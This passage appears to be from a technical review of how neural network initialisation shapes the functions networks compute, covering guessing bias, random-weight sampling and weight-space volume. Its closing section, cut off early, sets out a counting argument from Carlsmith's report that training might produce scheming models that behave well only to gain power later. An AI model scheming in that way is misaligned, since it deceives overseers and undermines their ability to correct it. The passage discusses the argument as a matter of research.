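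Later work recovered much of this loss by changing only how training starts or proceeds. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) regained the lost speed per step by limiting how far some attention weights move from their starting values. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) trained transformers without skips by combining a different initialisation, a different optimiser and rescaled attention. These networks were easier to compress than residual ones but still less accurate. The results suggest that skips help transformers mainly by making them easier to train, although a new initialisation also changes the prior over functions.

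The best evidence for a separate bias comes from Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*. To control for ease of training, they replaced some of the networks' nonlinear parts with linear ones after training. Networks whose paths had different depths, as in a residual network, consistently outperformed networks whose paths all had the same depth. This suggests that a mixture of depths suits real data, but the experiments used trained networks and did not measure P(f).

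Yang and Schoenholz trained residual networks with many weight scales and depths on handwritten digits, and their results count against a simple version of the bias explanation. The similarity u, which determines the shape of a wide random network's function, did not predict accuracy. The growth of the gradient at initialisation predicted the best settings for tanh networks, and the distance between the representations of two inputs predicted them for ReLU networks.

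A cleaner test would use guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, so ease of training plays no role. If residual networks found this way generalised better than plain ones, the difference would come from the prior over functions. Another test would use a complex target rule. A bias towards simple functions should then make residual networks generalise worse than plain ones trained to the same error, whereas easier training should still help them. Teney and colleagues ran this kind of test on activation functions, but not on skip connections.

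## Why do some untrained networks give most inputs the same answer?

Most untrained deep ReLU networks give every input the same label, because their output barely changes from one input to the next. The effect also appears in networks with only one or two layers. It is a bias in the everyday sense, since the network strongly favours one answer.

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, named the effect and demonstrated it on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They used untrained convolutional networks with two layers, each followed by pooling, which merges small groups of values into one. With tanh and average pooling, the networks usually labelled about half the photographs "dog". With ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, the share was usually close to 0% or 100%. A random function would almost always put between 45%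 and 55% of 1000 photographs in each class.

The favoured class changes from one draw of the weights to the next. The weights leading to "cat" come from the same distribution as those leading to "dog", so over many draws each class is favoured equally often. The prior over functions favours those that give nearly every input the same answer, whichever answer that is. Mingard and colleagues found the same bias in tables of zeros and ones.

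### How random weights create a favourite

A classifier usually has one output neuron per class, and the largest output determines the label. Each output neuron computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, using its own random weights. A ReLU activation is never negative, so its average over the data is positive (about 0.40 if the input to the ReLU is a standard normal variable). The weighted sum of these averages is a constant that forms part of the neuron's output for every input. This constant differs between output neurons because their weights differ, and the class with the largest constant has an advantage on every input.

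The head start matters only if it is large compared with how much the outputs vary between inputs. Francazi and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

γ = (variance of the constant across draws of the weights) / (variance of an output across inputs)

For one wide ReLU layer and data centred on zero, the square of the average activation is 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159, and the average of the squared activation is 0.5. The difference, 0.341, is the part that varies between inputs, so γ is 0.159/0.341 ≈ 0.47. For tanh, the average activation is zero, so γ is also zero.

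In the infinite-width limit, the share of inputs that go to a given one of two classes is

G = Φ(√γ × δ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and δ is a standard normal number determined by the random weights. If γ is 0, the share is always one half. If γ is 1, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If γ is above 1, most networks have a share near 0 or 1.

Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, proved that the similarity u between a network's outputs for two unrelated inputs is γ/(1 + γ). The constant is the part that the two outputs share. The correlation map gives u at any depth, so γ can be calculated from it. The last column of the table shows the median share of inputs assigned to the favoured class in infinitely wide ReLU networks with two classes and centred data.

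| Hidden ReLU layers | Similarity u | γ | Typical share of the favoured class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18 | 99.8% |

Depth amplifies the bias but doesn't cause it. If unrelated inputs start with a similarity of 0, tanh layers without random constants keep it at 0 at any depth. The first ReLU layer raises it to 0.32, and each further ReLU layer makes the inputs more alike.

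Other design choices can start or strengthen the bias:

- **Data that are not centred.** Suppose each pixel is an independent uniform number between 0 and 1. Any two images then have a similarity of 0.75, so γ is 3 even for a network with no activation function, and the favoured class typically gets about 88% of the inputs.
- **Max pooling.** The largest of several values has a much higher average, while its variance grows only a little. Pooling over groups of four after a single ReLU layer raises the squared average from 0.159 to about 1.09 but the variance only from 0.341 to about 0.45, so γ rises from 0.47 to about 2.4.
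- **Random constants in each neuron.** They make inputs more alike, so even tanh networks can have a favourite.

The mechanism also suggests a remedy. Francazi and colleagues showed that shifting the ReLU so that its average output is zero removes the bias.

The theory assumes random inputs, but the bias also appeared with real images in convolutional networks, residual networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which process images using only fully connected layers. Real images made the bias stronger because they resemble one another. Attaching a new, untrained output layer to a trained image network also produced the bias.

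### Normalising before or after the activation

Normalisation can remove these constants, but only if it is applied in the right place. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) compared layer normalisation, which uses the average over a layer's neurons for one input, with batch normalisation, which uses the average over many inputs for one neuron.

| Design of each ReLU layer | Bias with one hidden layer | Bias as depth grows |
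|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | moderate | grows |
| Layer normalisation before the ReLU | moderate | grows |
| Batch normalisation before the ReLU | moderate | stays the same |
| Either kind after the ReLU | almost none | almost none |

Layer normalisation before the ReLU has little effect because, in a wide layer, it only rescales the signal. Batch normalisation in the same position subtracts each neuron's average over the data, which removes the constants that earlier layers built up. The ReLU then creates new constants, so γ stays at about 0.47 at every depth. When placed after the ReLU, both kinds of normalisation subtract the positive average that the ReLU produces, so no class is favoured.

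The predictions matched simulations on random inputs and on CIFAR-10. The fit was looser on handwritten digits, because many pixels have similar values in every image, but normalising before the activation still gave more bias than normalising after it.

Moving batch normalisation from before to after the ReLU in a nine-layer residual network made it learn CIFAR-10 faster and even out its guesses sooner. That change affects more than the guessing bias, so the experiment doesn't show which effect sped up learning. A cleaner comparison used random initialisations of the same single-hidden-layer network, sorted by how evenly they split the data. Balanced and unbalanced networks learned at different speeds, and early in training the unbalanced ones stayed more accurate on the favoured class than on the other.

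### What the bias does to accuracy

An unbalanced set of guesses limits accuracy. Suppose there are N equally common classes and a network gives a share G of all inputs to one of them. Only 1/N of the inputs belong to that class, so at least G − 1/N of the answers are wrong:

accuracy ≤ 1 − (G − 1/N)

A network that gives 90% of its guesses to one class can be at most 60% accurate when there are two equally common classes, and at most 20% accurate when there are ten. This limit hardly matters for an untrained network, which is no better than chance anyway, but training has to remove the imbalance before the network can become accurate. Francazi and colleagues (2024) varied γ in an MLP-Mixer by shifting the data, and found that a higher γ made the imbalance last longer and delayed the gain in accuracy.

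The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, also affects how quickly training removes the imbalance. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) started with an untrained 50-layer residual network that gave one CIFAR-10 class a probability of nearly 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, corrects the network most strongly when the right class has a low probability. With it, the average probabilities of all ten classes converged to about 0.1 during the first pass through the data, then rose together. With a loss that ignores examples whose labelled class has a probability below 0.1, on the grounds that such labels are often wrong, the favoured class dominated for all 20 passes and accuracy on the other nine stayed poor.

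Bassi and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that networks train best from a biased start. At the edge of chaos, where gradients are most stable, inputs become more alike with depth, so a deep network starts out strongly favouring one answer. When they trained tanh networks to distinguish two classes of clothing images, the networks at the edge of chaos had the most lopsided initial guesses and learned fastest, while the balanced networks learned poorly.

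The findings of Francazi and colleagues are compatible with those of Bassi and colleagues. Francazi and colleagues changed the data or the random draw and kept the weight scale fixed, so they compared networks with similar gradients. Bassi and colleagues changed the weight scale, and the large weights that balance a tanh network's guesses also make its gradients explode. The bias slows training, but unstable gradients slow it more. At the edge of chaos, training removes the bias within the first steps.

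### The same effect in Bayesian networks

Researchers had already seen this effect in Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network starts from a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, and updates it with the training data. A network drawn from the prior is therefore a random, untrained network. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that when the prior was a standard normal distribution, such a network gave nearly the same class probabilities to every training image, with most of the probability on a few classes. They concluded that this prior was bad.

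Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reproduced the effect using weights with a variance of 10, but attributed it to the scale of the weights. A classifier converts its outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each output, so a class whose output is 10 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable. They also found that predictions averaged over many draws of the weights were reasonable, and argued that even a small amount of data corrects the preference for one class. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, later found no strong evidence that standard normal priors are particularly bad.

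The theory of guessing bias suggests that the weight scale explains how confident an untrained network is, but not why it prefers one class. In a plain ReLU network without biases, scaling down the weights shrinks all outputs by the same factor. The probabilities become more equal, but each input keeps the same top class, and γ doesn't change. The preference depends on how similar the outputs are for different inputs. Wilson and Izmailov make the related point that the prior's covariance function, which describes this similarity, keeps influencing the result even with very large datasets, whereas the scale does not.

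### Favourite tokens in untrained language models

A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. The first evidence of bias in untrained language models came in 2023, when Micah Goldblum and colleagues showed that they favour whole sequences of low complexity. Teney and colleagues confirmed this in their GPT-2 test and found that greater depth magnified the differences between activations. They suggest that the bias could explain why trained language models tend to repeat themselves. A model that kept choosing from the same few tokens would produce low-complexity sequences, but a complexity score doesn't show whether this causes the bias.

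Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, measured the preference for tokens directly by feeding random token sequences to untrained models and recording the most likely next token for each sequence. The table gives the share of sequences on which each model made its most common prediction.

| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens of input | 256 tokens | 1024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
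| Small GPT-2, 12 layers | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2, 12 layers | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights, 24 layers | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights, 24 layers | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2, 12 layers | 42 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Small LLaMA-2, 12 layers | 43 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

The seed is the number that determines the random draw of the weights. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, and its percentages and p-values are consistent with a sample of 2000 sequences. If its predictions were random, the most common token would come up two or three times in that sample, or about 0.1% of the time. The largest percentage for GPT-2 is about a hundred times that.

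Every GPT-2 model favoured one output token, and longer inputs strengthened this bias. The favoured token depended on the seed, and sometimes on input length as well. The larger GPT-2 favoured token 23062 with seed 42 and token 20694 with seed 43 at all three input lengths, but the small GPT-2 with seed 42 favoured a different token at each length.

### How activations and attention combine

Each transformer block contains an attention step and a small fully connected network. Li and colleagues fed random inputs to 12-layer stacks containing one or both of these parts and measured the average similarity between the final representations of unrelated sequences. The similarity was 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with the fully connected networks alone and 0.46 with both.

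The fully connected part creates the similarity through the mechanism already described, because GELU, like ReLU, has a positive average output. Layer normalisation strengthens the effect here by making the inputs to GELU larger, since GELU is nearly a straight line for small inputs. Normalisation raised the standard deviation of these inputs from about 0.011 to about 0.55, which raises GELU's average output from less than 1% of its typical size to about a third.

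Attention then amplifies the similarity. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors up to that position, and in an untrained model the weights are nearly equal. Averaging preserves what the vectors have in common and cancels much of what differs. If unrelated tokens have similarity ρ, averages over two separate sequences of T tokens have similarity

ρ′ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T)

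A single ReLU layer gives ρ = 1/π, or about 0.32, and averaging over 128 tokens raises this to 0.98. A second ReLU layer in place of the averaging would raise it only to 0.49. Averaging over more tokens raises the similarity further, so longer inputs strengthen the preference for one answer. If ρ is 0, averaging leaves it at 0, so attention alone does not create this preference. A real block adds the average to the token's own vector instead of replacing that vector, so the similarity in a full model is lower.

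A similarity of 0.46 would give the favoured class about 73% of the inputs if there were only two classes. With 50,000 tokens, the share is much smaller because the favoured token has many more competitors. We can model each token's score as a constant plus a part that varies with the input, scaled so that the total has a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 50,000 constants is then about 2.9, while the best score among the other tokens is usually about 4.2. The token with the largest constant has the highest score on roughly 3% of inputs, which is close to the lower figures measured for the small GPT-2.

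### Why the effect nearly vanishes in LLaMA-2

Li and colleagues describe the preference as robust across architectures, but their LLaMA-2 figures support this only weakly. In 10,000 random choices from LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most common token would usually appear four or five times. The model's favourite tokens appeared six to nine times, at most about twice as often as chance would give.

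They don't explain the gap, but the activation function is the most likely cause. LLaMA-2 uses SwiGLU, which passes one weighted sum through Swish and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The second sum is negative as often as it is positive and, in a wide layer, nearly independent of the first. The product therefore averages about zero over random inputs, even though Swish itself has a positive average. According to the condition that Francazi and colleagues (2024) derived, such a layer does not make the network favour one answer.

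The other differences between the models are less promising explanations. LLaMA-2 uses RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's values without subtracting their mean, but Francazi and colleagues (2026) showed that this is equivalent to layer normalisation at initialisation. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, whereas LLaMA-2 uses two. Both models' output matrices are random, so using separate matrices shouldn't remove a direction that all inputs share. Swapping the two models' activation functions would test whether they cause the difference. If they do, strong token preferences are a feature of transformers with GELU-like activations, not of transformers in general.

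### Attention sinks

Li and colleagues also connect the untrained state to attention sinks, the tendency of many trained language models to direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a sequence, whatever that token is. Before training, the attention output at position i averages i roughly independent vectors, so its variance is proportional to 1/i, and only the first token keeps its full variance. They argue that this outlier gives training a stable reference point, which then becomes the sink.

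To test this, they trained small LLaMA-2 models with the attention output at position i multiplied by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length, so that all positions started with the same variance. They counted an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) as a sink if it gave the first token more than 25% of its attention on average. The standard model had many sinks, and the rescaled model had almost none. The rescaled model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about the same as the standard model's, at 21.02 against 21.33 on one test set and 30.48 against 30.36 on another.

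The experiment is good evidence that unequal variance helps to produce sinks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting state, because the rescaling stayed in place throughout training. Sinks also have a different origin from favourite tokens. Averaging produces the unequal variance even without an asymmetric activation, and the sinks appeared in LLaMA-2 models, where the token preference is barely detectable.

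### What remains of the seed after training

Li and colleagues report that the seed's influence survives training. They examined the numbers in the last hidden layer because training changes token predictions directly. In an untrained model, a few of these numbers are the largest for an unusually high share of random inputs. They trained a model from seed 42 on web text and compared its 50 most biased numbers with those of its untrained version. The correlations across random inputs were small but consistently higher than for a model trained from another seed.

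They turned this into a test of whether two models share an origin. The test takes the numbers with high averages in both models, correlates them over random inputs, and checks whether the correlations exceed those between unrelated random outputs. They applied it to four LLaMA-style models trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the seeds differed. Each model matched its own starting weights, with p-values from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003, and none matched another's at their threshold of 0.01. Qwen-style models, based on another family of language models, gave the same pattern.

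The test also linked LLaMA-2-7B to CodeLlama, a version of it trained on a further 500 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence about initialisation, because LLaMA-2-7B was already trained and the two models could share patterns it had learned.

The seed therefore leaves a faint but detectable statistical trace in the hidden layer. Li and colleagues did not show that a trained model still favours the token it favoured at the start, and most of their evidence for persistence comes from LLaMA-style and Qwen-style models, not from the GPT-2 models with strong preferences. Other features of the starting weights may not survive training. Das and colleagues found that many training methods almost completely erase the effect of the weight scale.

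## Do random networks that fit the training data also generalise?

A trained network's answers depend on both the prior over functions that comes with its architecture and the path gradient descent takes through the weights. One way to study the prior alone is guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws a complete new set of random weights until the network labels every training example correctly. Because this method never adjusts a weight, any success on new inputs must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from.

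### What guess-and-check returns

Let S be a training set of m labelled examples, and let P(S) be the probability that a random network gets all of them right. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over every function f that fits S. Guess-and-check draws random networks until one fits S, which takes about 1/P(S) draws. It returns a particular fitting function f with probability P(f)/P(S), so the functions that fit S keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior.

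The single neuron with one binary input is a small example of this. With its weight and bias drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, it computes "always 0" with probability 3/8 and copies its input with probability 1/8. If the only training example gives the input 0 the label 0, only those two tables fit, so P(S) is 1/2 and guess-and-check returns "always 0" three times out of four. The neuron therefore labels the unseen input correctly 75% of the time if the true rule is "always 0", but only 25% of the time if the true rule is to copy the input. Drawing uniformly from the fitting tables would give 50% in both cases.

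### Why a high P(S) means a low error

P(S) also limits how often guess-and-check goes wrong on new inputs. Add the training examples one at a time, and let eᵢ be the share of networks fitting the first i − 1 examples that get example i wrong. Each example then leaves a fraction 1 − eᵢ of the remaining networks, so

P(S) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₘ)

The logarithm ln(1/(1 − e)) is never smaller than e, so the average of the eᵢ is at most ln(1/P(S))/m. If the examples are independent draws, eᵢ is also an unbiased estimate of the error that guess-and-check would make on a new input after seeing i − 1 examples. This gives the rough bound

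error ≲ ln(1/P(S)) / m

Suppose P(S) is 2⁻²⁰ and there are 200 examples. Guess-and-check needs about a million draws, ln(1/P(S)) is 13.9, and the bound is 13.9/200, or about 7%. This bounds the average error over all stages of learning, from no examples to 199, and the early stages normally have larger errors. For the final network, Louis (2024) gives a slightly looser bound of roughly (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ))/m, which holds with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the bound in this case is 8.4%.

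The bound would be useless if we sampled functions uniformly. A random function fits 200 yes-or-no labels with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, which gives an error limit of ln 2, or 69%, while a coin toss is wrong only half the time. Uniform sampling does exactly as well as a coin toss because, for any training labels, each way of labelling the unseen inputs belongs to exactly one fitting function, and all of these functions are equally likely. In the seven-input system with 64 rows seen, 2⁶⁴ tables fit. A table drawn uniformly from them gets 32 of the other 64 rows right on average, whatever the true rule is, and has about a one in 220 billion chance of getting at least 58 right.

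For real image datasets, P(S) is far too small to measure by counting successes. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) instead approximates it by replacing the random network with its infinite-width Gaussian process. Louis reports that the resulting bounds were relatively tight for fully connected and convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and that they rose, as the real error did, when more of the labels were random. Mingard and colleagues add that the bound captures the effects of architecture and dataset size. But the bound is proved for guess-and-check, and these comparisons used networks trained with an optimiser, so they support the prior-based view only as far as training picks functions the way guess-and-check does.

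### Why a large network can have a high P(S)

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that making a network larger need not reduce P(S) much if a small network could have produced the labels, even though there are more weights to get right. They call the small network the teacher and the large random one the student.

Suppose the teacher and student both have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 10 hidden neurons in the teacher and 1000 in the student. Each of the student's weights and biases takes one of 16 values, including 0, with equal probability. The student reproduces the teacher if 10 of its hidden neurons have the same weights and biases as the teacher's, its output neuron has the teacher's bias and weights for those 10, and its output weights for the other 990 are zero. That fixes 2,011 of the student's 102,001 weights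 and biases. The other 99,990 belong to hidden neurons that have no effect on the output, so they can take any value.

The student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 16⁻²⁰¹¹. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this probability, which has a magnitude of about 5,600, so roughly 110,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 5% with high probability. The same calculation with all of the student's weights would require 5.7 million examples. Among networks that fit the training data, the share that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the training set grows beyond the required size.

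The proof relies on weights that can be exactly zero, although Buzaglo and colleagues derived a similar result for two-layer networks with continuous weights, assuming that the teacher separates the classes by a margin. The assumption of a narrow teacher is harder to check, since nobody knows how small a network could label photographs perfectly. The theorem also does not show whether gradient descent would generalise better from the same data, and experiments on this have given conflicting results.

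### Sixteen images of handwritten digits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022) that guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training data, generalises about as well as stochastic gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data, so an optimiser needs no special preference for good solutions. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training images.

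Good generalisation was not inevitable in this set-up, because the network can fit every training image while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. For larger training sets, where guess-and-check would take too long, Chiang and colleagues tried searches that improve the weights step by step without gradients. These generalised about as well as gradient descent, but in slides for a talk they say that the searches don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

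For their main result, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after correcting each loss for the size of the network's weights. A fair comparison needs this correction because multiplying the weights of a ReLU network can lower its loss without changing any label. According to the slides, gradient descent would do much better without the restriction to similar losses, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses.

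In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the agreement to the starting weights. For a layer fed by 400 neurons, He initialisation gives the weights a standard deviation of 0.07, while drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1 gives 0.58. The larger weights produce very large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network labels the training examples correctly. The gradients then vanish, and training stops with the decision boundary still close to the examples.

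They produced 2000 LeNets by each method from the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Every network labelled all 16 correctly.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights start between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change any of its predicted labels. Peleg and Hein took networks found by guess-and-check and trained them further with gradient descent. Almost all of them improved, even though they already classified every training example correctly.

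Comparing only networks with similar losses still doesn't establish the original claim, because it removes much of the effect under study. A low corrected loss means the boundary lies far from the training images, and pushing the boundary away from them is part of what gradient descent does. Peleg and Hein also found that gradient descent generalised better at equal loss when they gave it proper starting weights and stopped it after one pass through the data.

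Still, 82.8% is well above the 50% that uniformly sampled functions would get. In this experiment the prior over functions cuts the error from 50% to about 17%, and gradient descent cuts it further to about 4%. The strong form of the volume hypothesis fails here, because the networks that gradient descent finds are not typical of those that fit the training data.

### Larger training sets

Sixteen images are very few, but guess-and-check can't handle many more. A random function fits 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion draws, and the chance that a random network fits also falls rapidly as examples are added. Any test with more data has to estimate volumes without drawing random networks until one fits.

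Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used algorithms from molecular simulation to compute the entropy of a network state, meaning the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. Their training sets were larger than guess-and-check can handle. In many of their tests, the largest volume at low training loss belonged to networks that did about as well on test data as those found by gradient descent, or better. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), reports results from four learning tasks, with a larger advantage in narrower networks. In one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

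Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they tested amounts in between. Their networks have binary weights, +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The base model has one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 neurons, with 75,958 weights in total, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They estimated the density of states g(A, Q), the number of these networks that label A training images and Q test images correctly.

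They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy. The program starts with any network and an arbitrary guess for g. At each step it flips a few weights, usually three to nine, and calculates the new A and Q. It moves to the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. Then it multiplies the estimate of g for its current combination of A and Q by a factor above 1. This raises the estimates for combinations it visits often, so it moves to them less, and in time it visits common and rare combinations about equally. Each time the visits even out, the program reduces the factor, and it stops when further corrections are negligible. The longest run took 645 hours.

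Among the networks with no training errors, the density peaks at one value of Q and falls off quickly on either side. Guess-and-check would almost certainly return a network near the peak, so the table uses the accuracy at the peak for random sampling. The last two columns give the accuracy of gradient descent, which uses all the images at each step, and stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches. All these accuracies are for the base model.

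| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

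Both datasets have ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. A typical random network that fits the training data beats this even with three images per class. On MNIST, gradient descent's advantage over these networks falls from 30 points to 13.5 as the training set grows from 30 to 600 images. With an extra convolutional layer, the advantage falls from 25.7 points to 8.3 at 300 images, then rises to 12.6 at 600.

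Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, a gap between random sampling and gradient descent remains at the largest training size in every case, and 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set. Whether the gap shrinks also depends on how it is measured. The difference in percentage points between any two learners must shrink as both approach 100% accuracy. But on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

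The amount of data may not fully explain why the results differ. Yang and colleagues often found that typical networks generalised as well as those trained by gradient descent, or better, whereas Pakman and colleagues found that they generalised worse at all three sizes. The two groups also used different networks and training methods. On Peleg and Hein's 16 digits, changing only the starting weights raised gradient descent's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%. Pakman and colleagues also restricted their networks to binary weights, and they don't claim that their numbers carry over to ordinary networks.

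They also doubt that volume is a good basic explanation. Whether a network generalises depends on the true rule as well as the training set, so whether good solutions fill most of the space can't depend on the architecture alone. They prefer to treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the simplicity bias at initialisation, which does not depend on any particular task.

### Do width and depth help?

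Wider networks usually generalise better after training. Peleg and Hein found that this benefit came from gradient descent. As they widened LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, gradient descent moved the decision boundary further from the training images, and accuracy rose. Guess-and-check gave nearly the same accuracy at every width, apart from a small gain among narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fit the training images also stayed constant. This agrees with the infinite-width theory, in which the correlation map does not depend on the number of neurons.

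Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess-and-check improves with width among networks with equal corrected loss. Peleg and Hein showed that this result depends on how the loss is corrected. Accuracy at a given loss rises with width if the output is divided by the size of the weights, but falls if the output is divided by its steepest slope over the images. The average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the safer measure.

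Guess-and-check generalised worse as depth increased, and gradient descent either stayed level or also got worse. Since both methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. The probability of fitting the training set also fell with depth, which they take as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions.

The results on random ReLU networks suggest a different reason for a low probability of fitting, which is that the functions can be too simple for the labels. Deeper networks tend to give nearly all inputs the same label. In the infinite-width theory, a ten-layer network typically gives 96% of inputs to one class. The probability that such a network correctly labels two unrelated examples, one from each class, is 0.96 × 0.04, or about 4%. For a random function, the probability is 25%. Peleg and Hein acknowledge that a preference for constant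 answers can make random networks worse than random functions on small training sets.

Pakman and colleagues saw different effects in their binary networks. Doubling the width of the hidden layer raised the accuracy of random sampling on MNIST by about two percentage points, and adding a layer had mixed results.

The answer is different again for matrix factorisation, in which a learner fills the gaps in a table of numbers by writing the table as a product of matrices. Guess-and-check provably improves with depth but gets worse with width, until gradient descent does better. The way random matrices multiply makes both results plausible. Each entry in a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so in the limit the entries become independent normal numbers, and the known entries carry no information about the missing ones. In a product of many matrices of fixed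 width, one direction comes to dominate, so the rows become almost proportional to each other, and a learner can infer many entries from a few.

Depth helps in that problem if the true table has the same simple structure as a deep random product. A deep random ReLU classifier tends to give every input the same label, which does not match a task with two equally common classes. The effect of depth on guess-and-check depends on how well the network's bias matches the task, so we shouldn't expect one rule to cover all networks.

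### The volume around a trained network

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that a larger dataset does, although those networks also fit the small one. It proposes that they occupy a smaller volume among the networks with low loss on the small dataset, so training is unlikely to find them. Its experiments also suggest that gradient descent is only modestly biased towards larger volumes. Peleg and Hein saw something similar in their narrowest network. It generalised well when trained on 400 images, so good weights exist at that width, but gradient descent did not find them with smaller training sets.

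Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a method for measuring such regions in large models. They define a neighbourhood as all the weights reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without changing the model's predictions by more than a set amount. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution fall in this neighbourhood.

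To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and measure how far the weights can move along each before the predictions change too much. In n dimensions, a direction that allows a distance r contributes in proportion to rⁿ. For a language model with 31 million weights, a direction that is just 1% longer than another counts for about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few exceptionally flat directions, which allow the longest distances, account for almost all of the average, and a random sample will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this bias. In large models they find these directions with gradient information that common optimisers already store. The method still tends to underestimate the volume.

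Researchers studied a version of Pythia (a family of small language models) with 31 million weights. They estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model at one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), a one followed by 360 million zeros. That is about 39 bits per weight. The chance of drawing some model that predicts text equally well must be higher, but the estimate still suggests that guess-and-check is very far from being able to find a language model.

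The logarithm of the local volume also measures information, because picking out a smaller neighbourhood from all possible weights takes more bits. Scherlis and Belrose found that this number of bits grows during language model training, and that networks which overfit and generalise badly sit in smaller neighbourhoods than networks which generalise well. The second result fits a version of the volume hypothesis that concerns the region around each trained network. It is also compatible with the finding that typical networks that fit the training data generalise worse than trained ones, because it only compares trained networks with each other. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't draw networks strictly in proportion to their prior probability, and favour a weaker claim about the total probability of whole regions.

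### Does counting show that trained models would scheme?

Arguments about volume and counting also appear in the debate over AI safety. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examined whether training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training only because this will help it gain power and pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting this is based on counting. A non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers with high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

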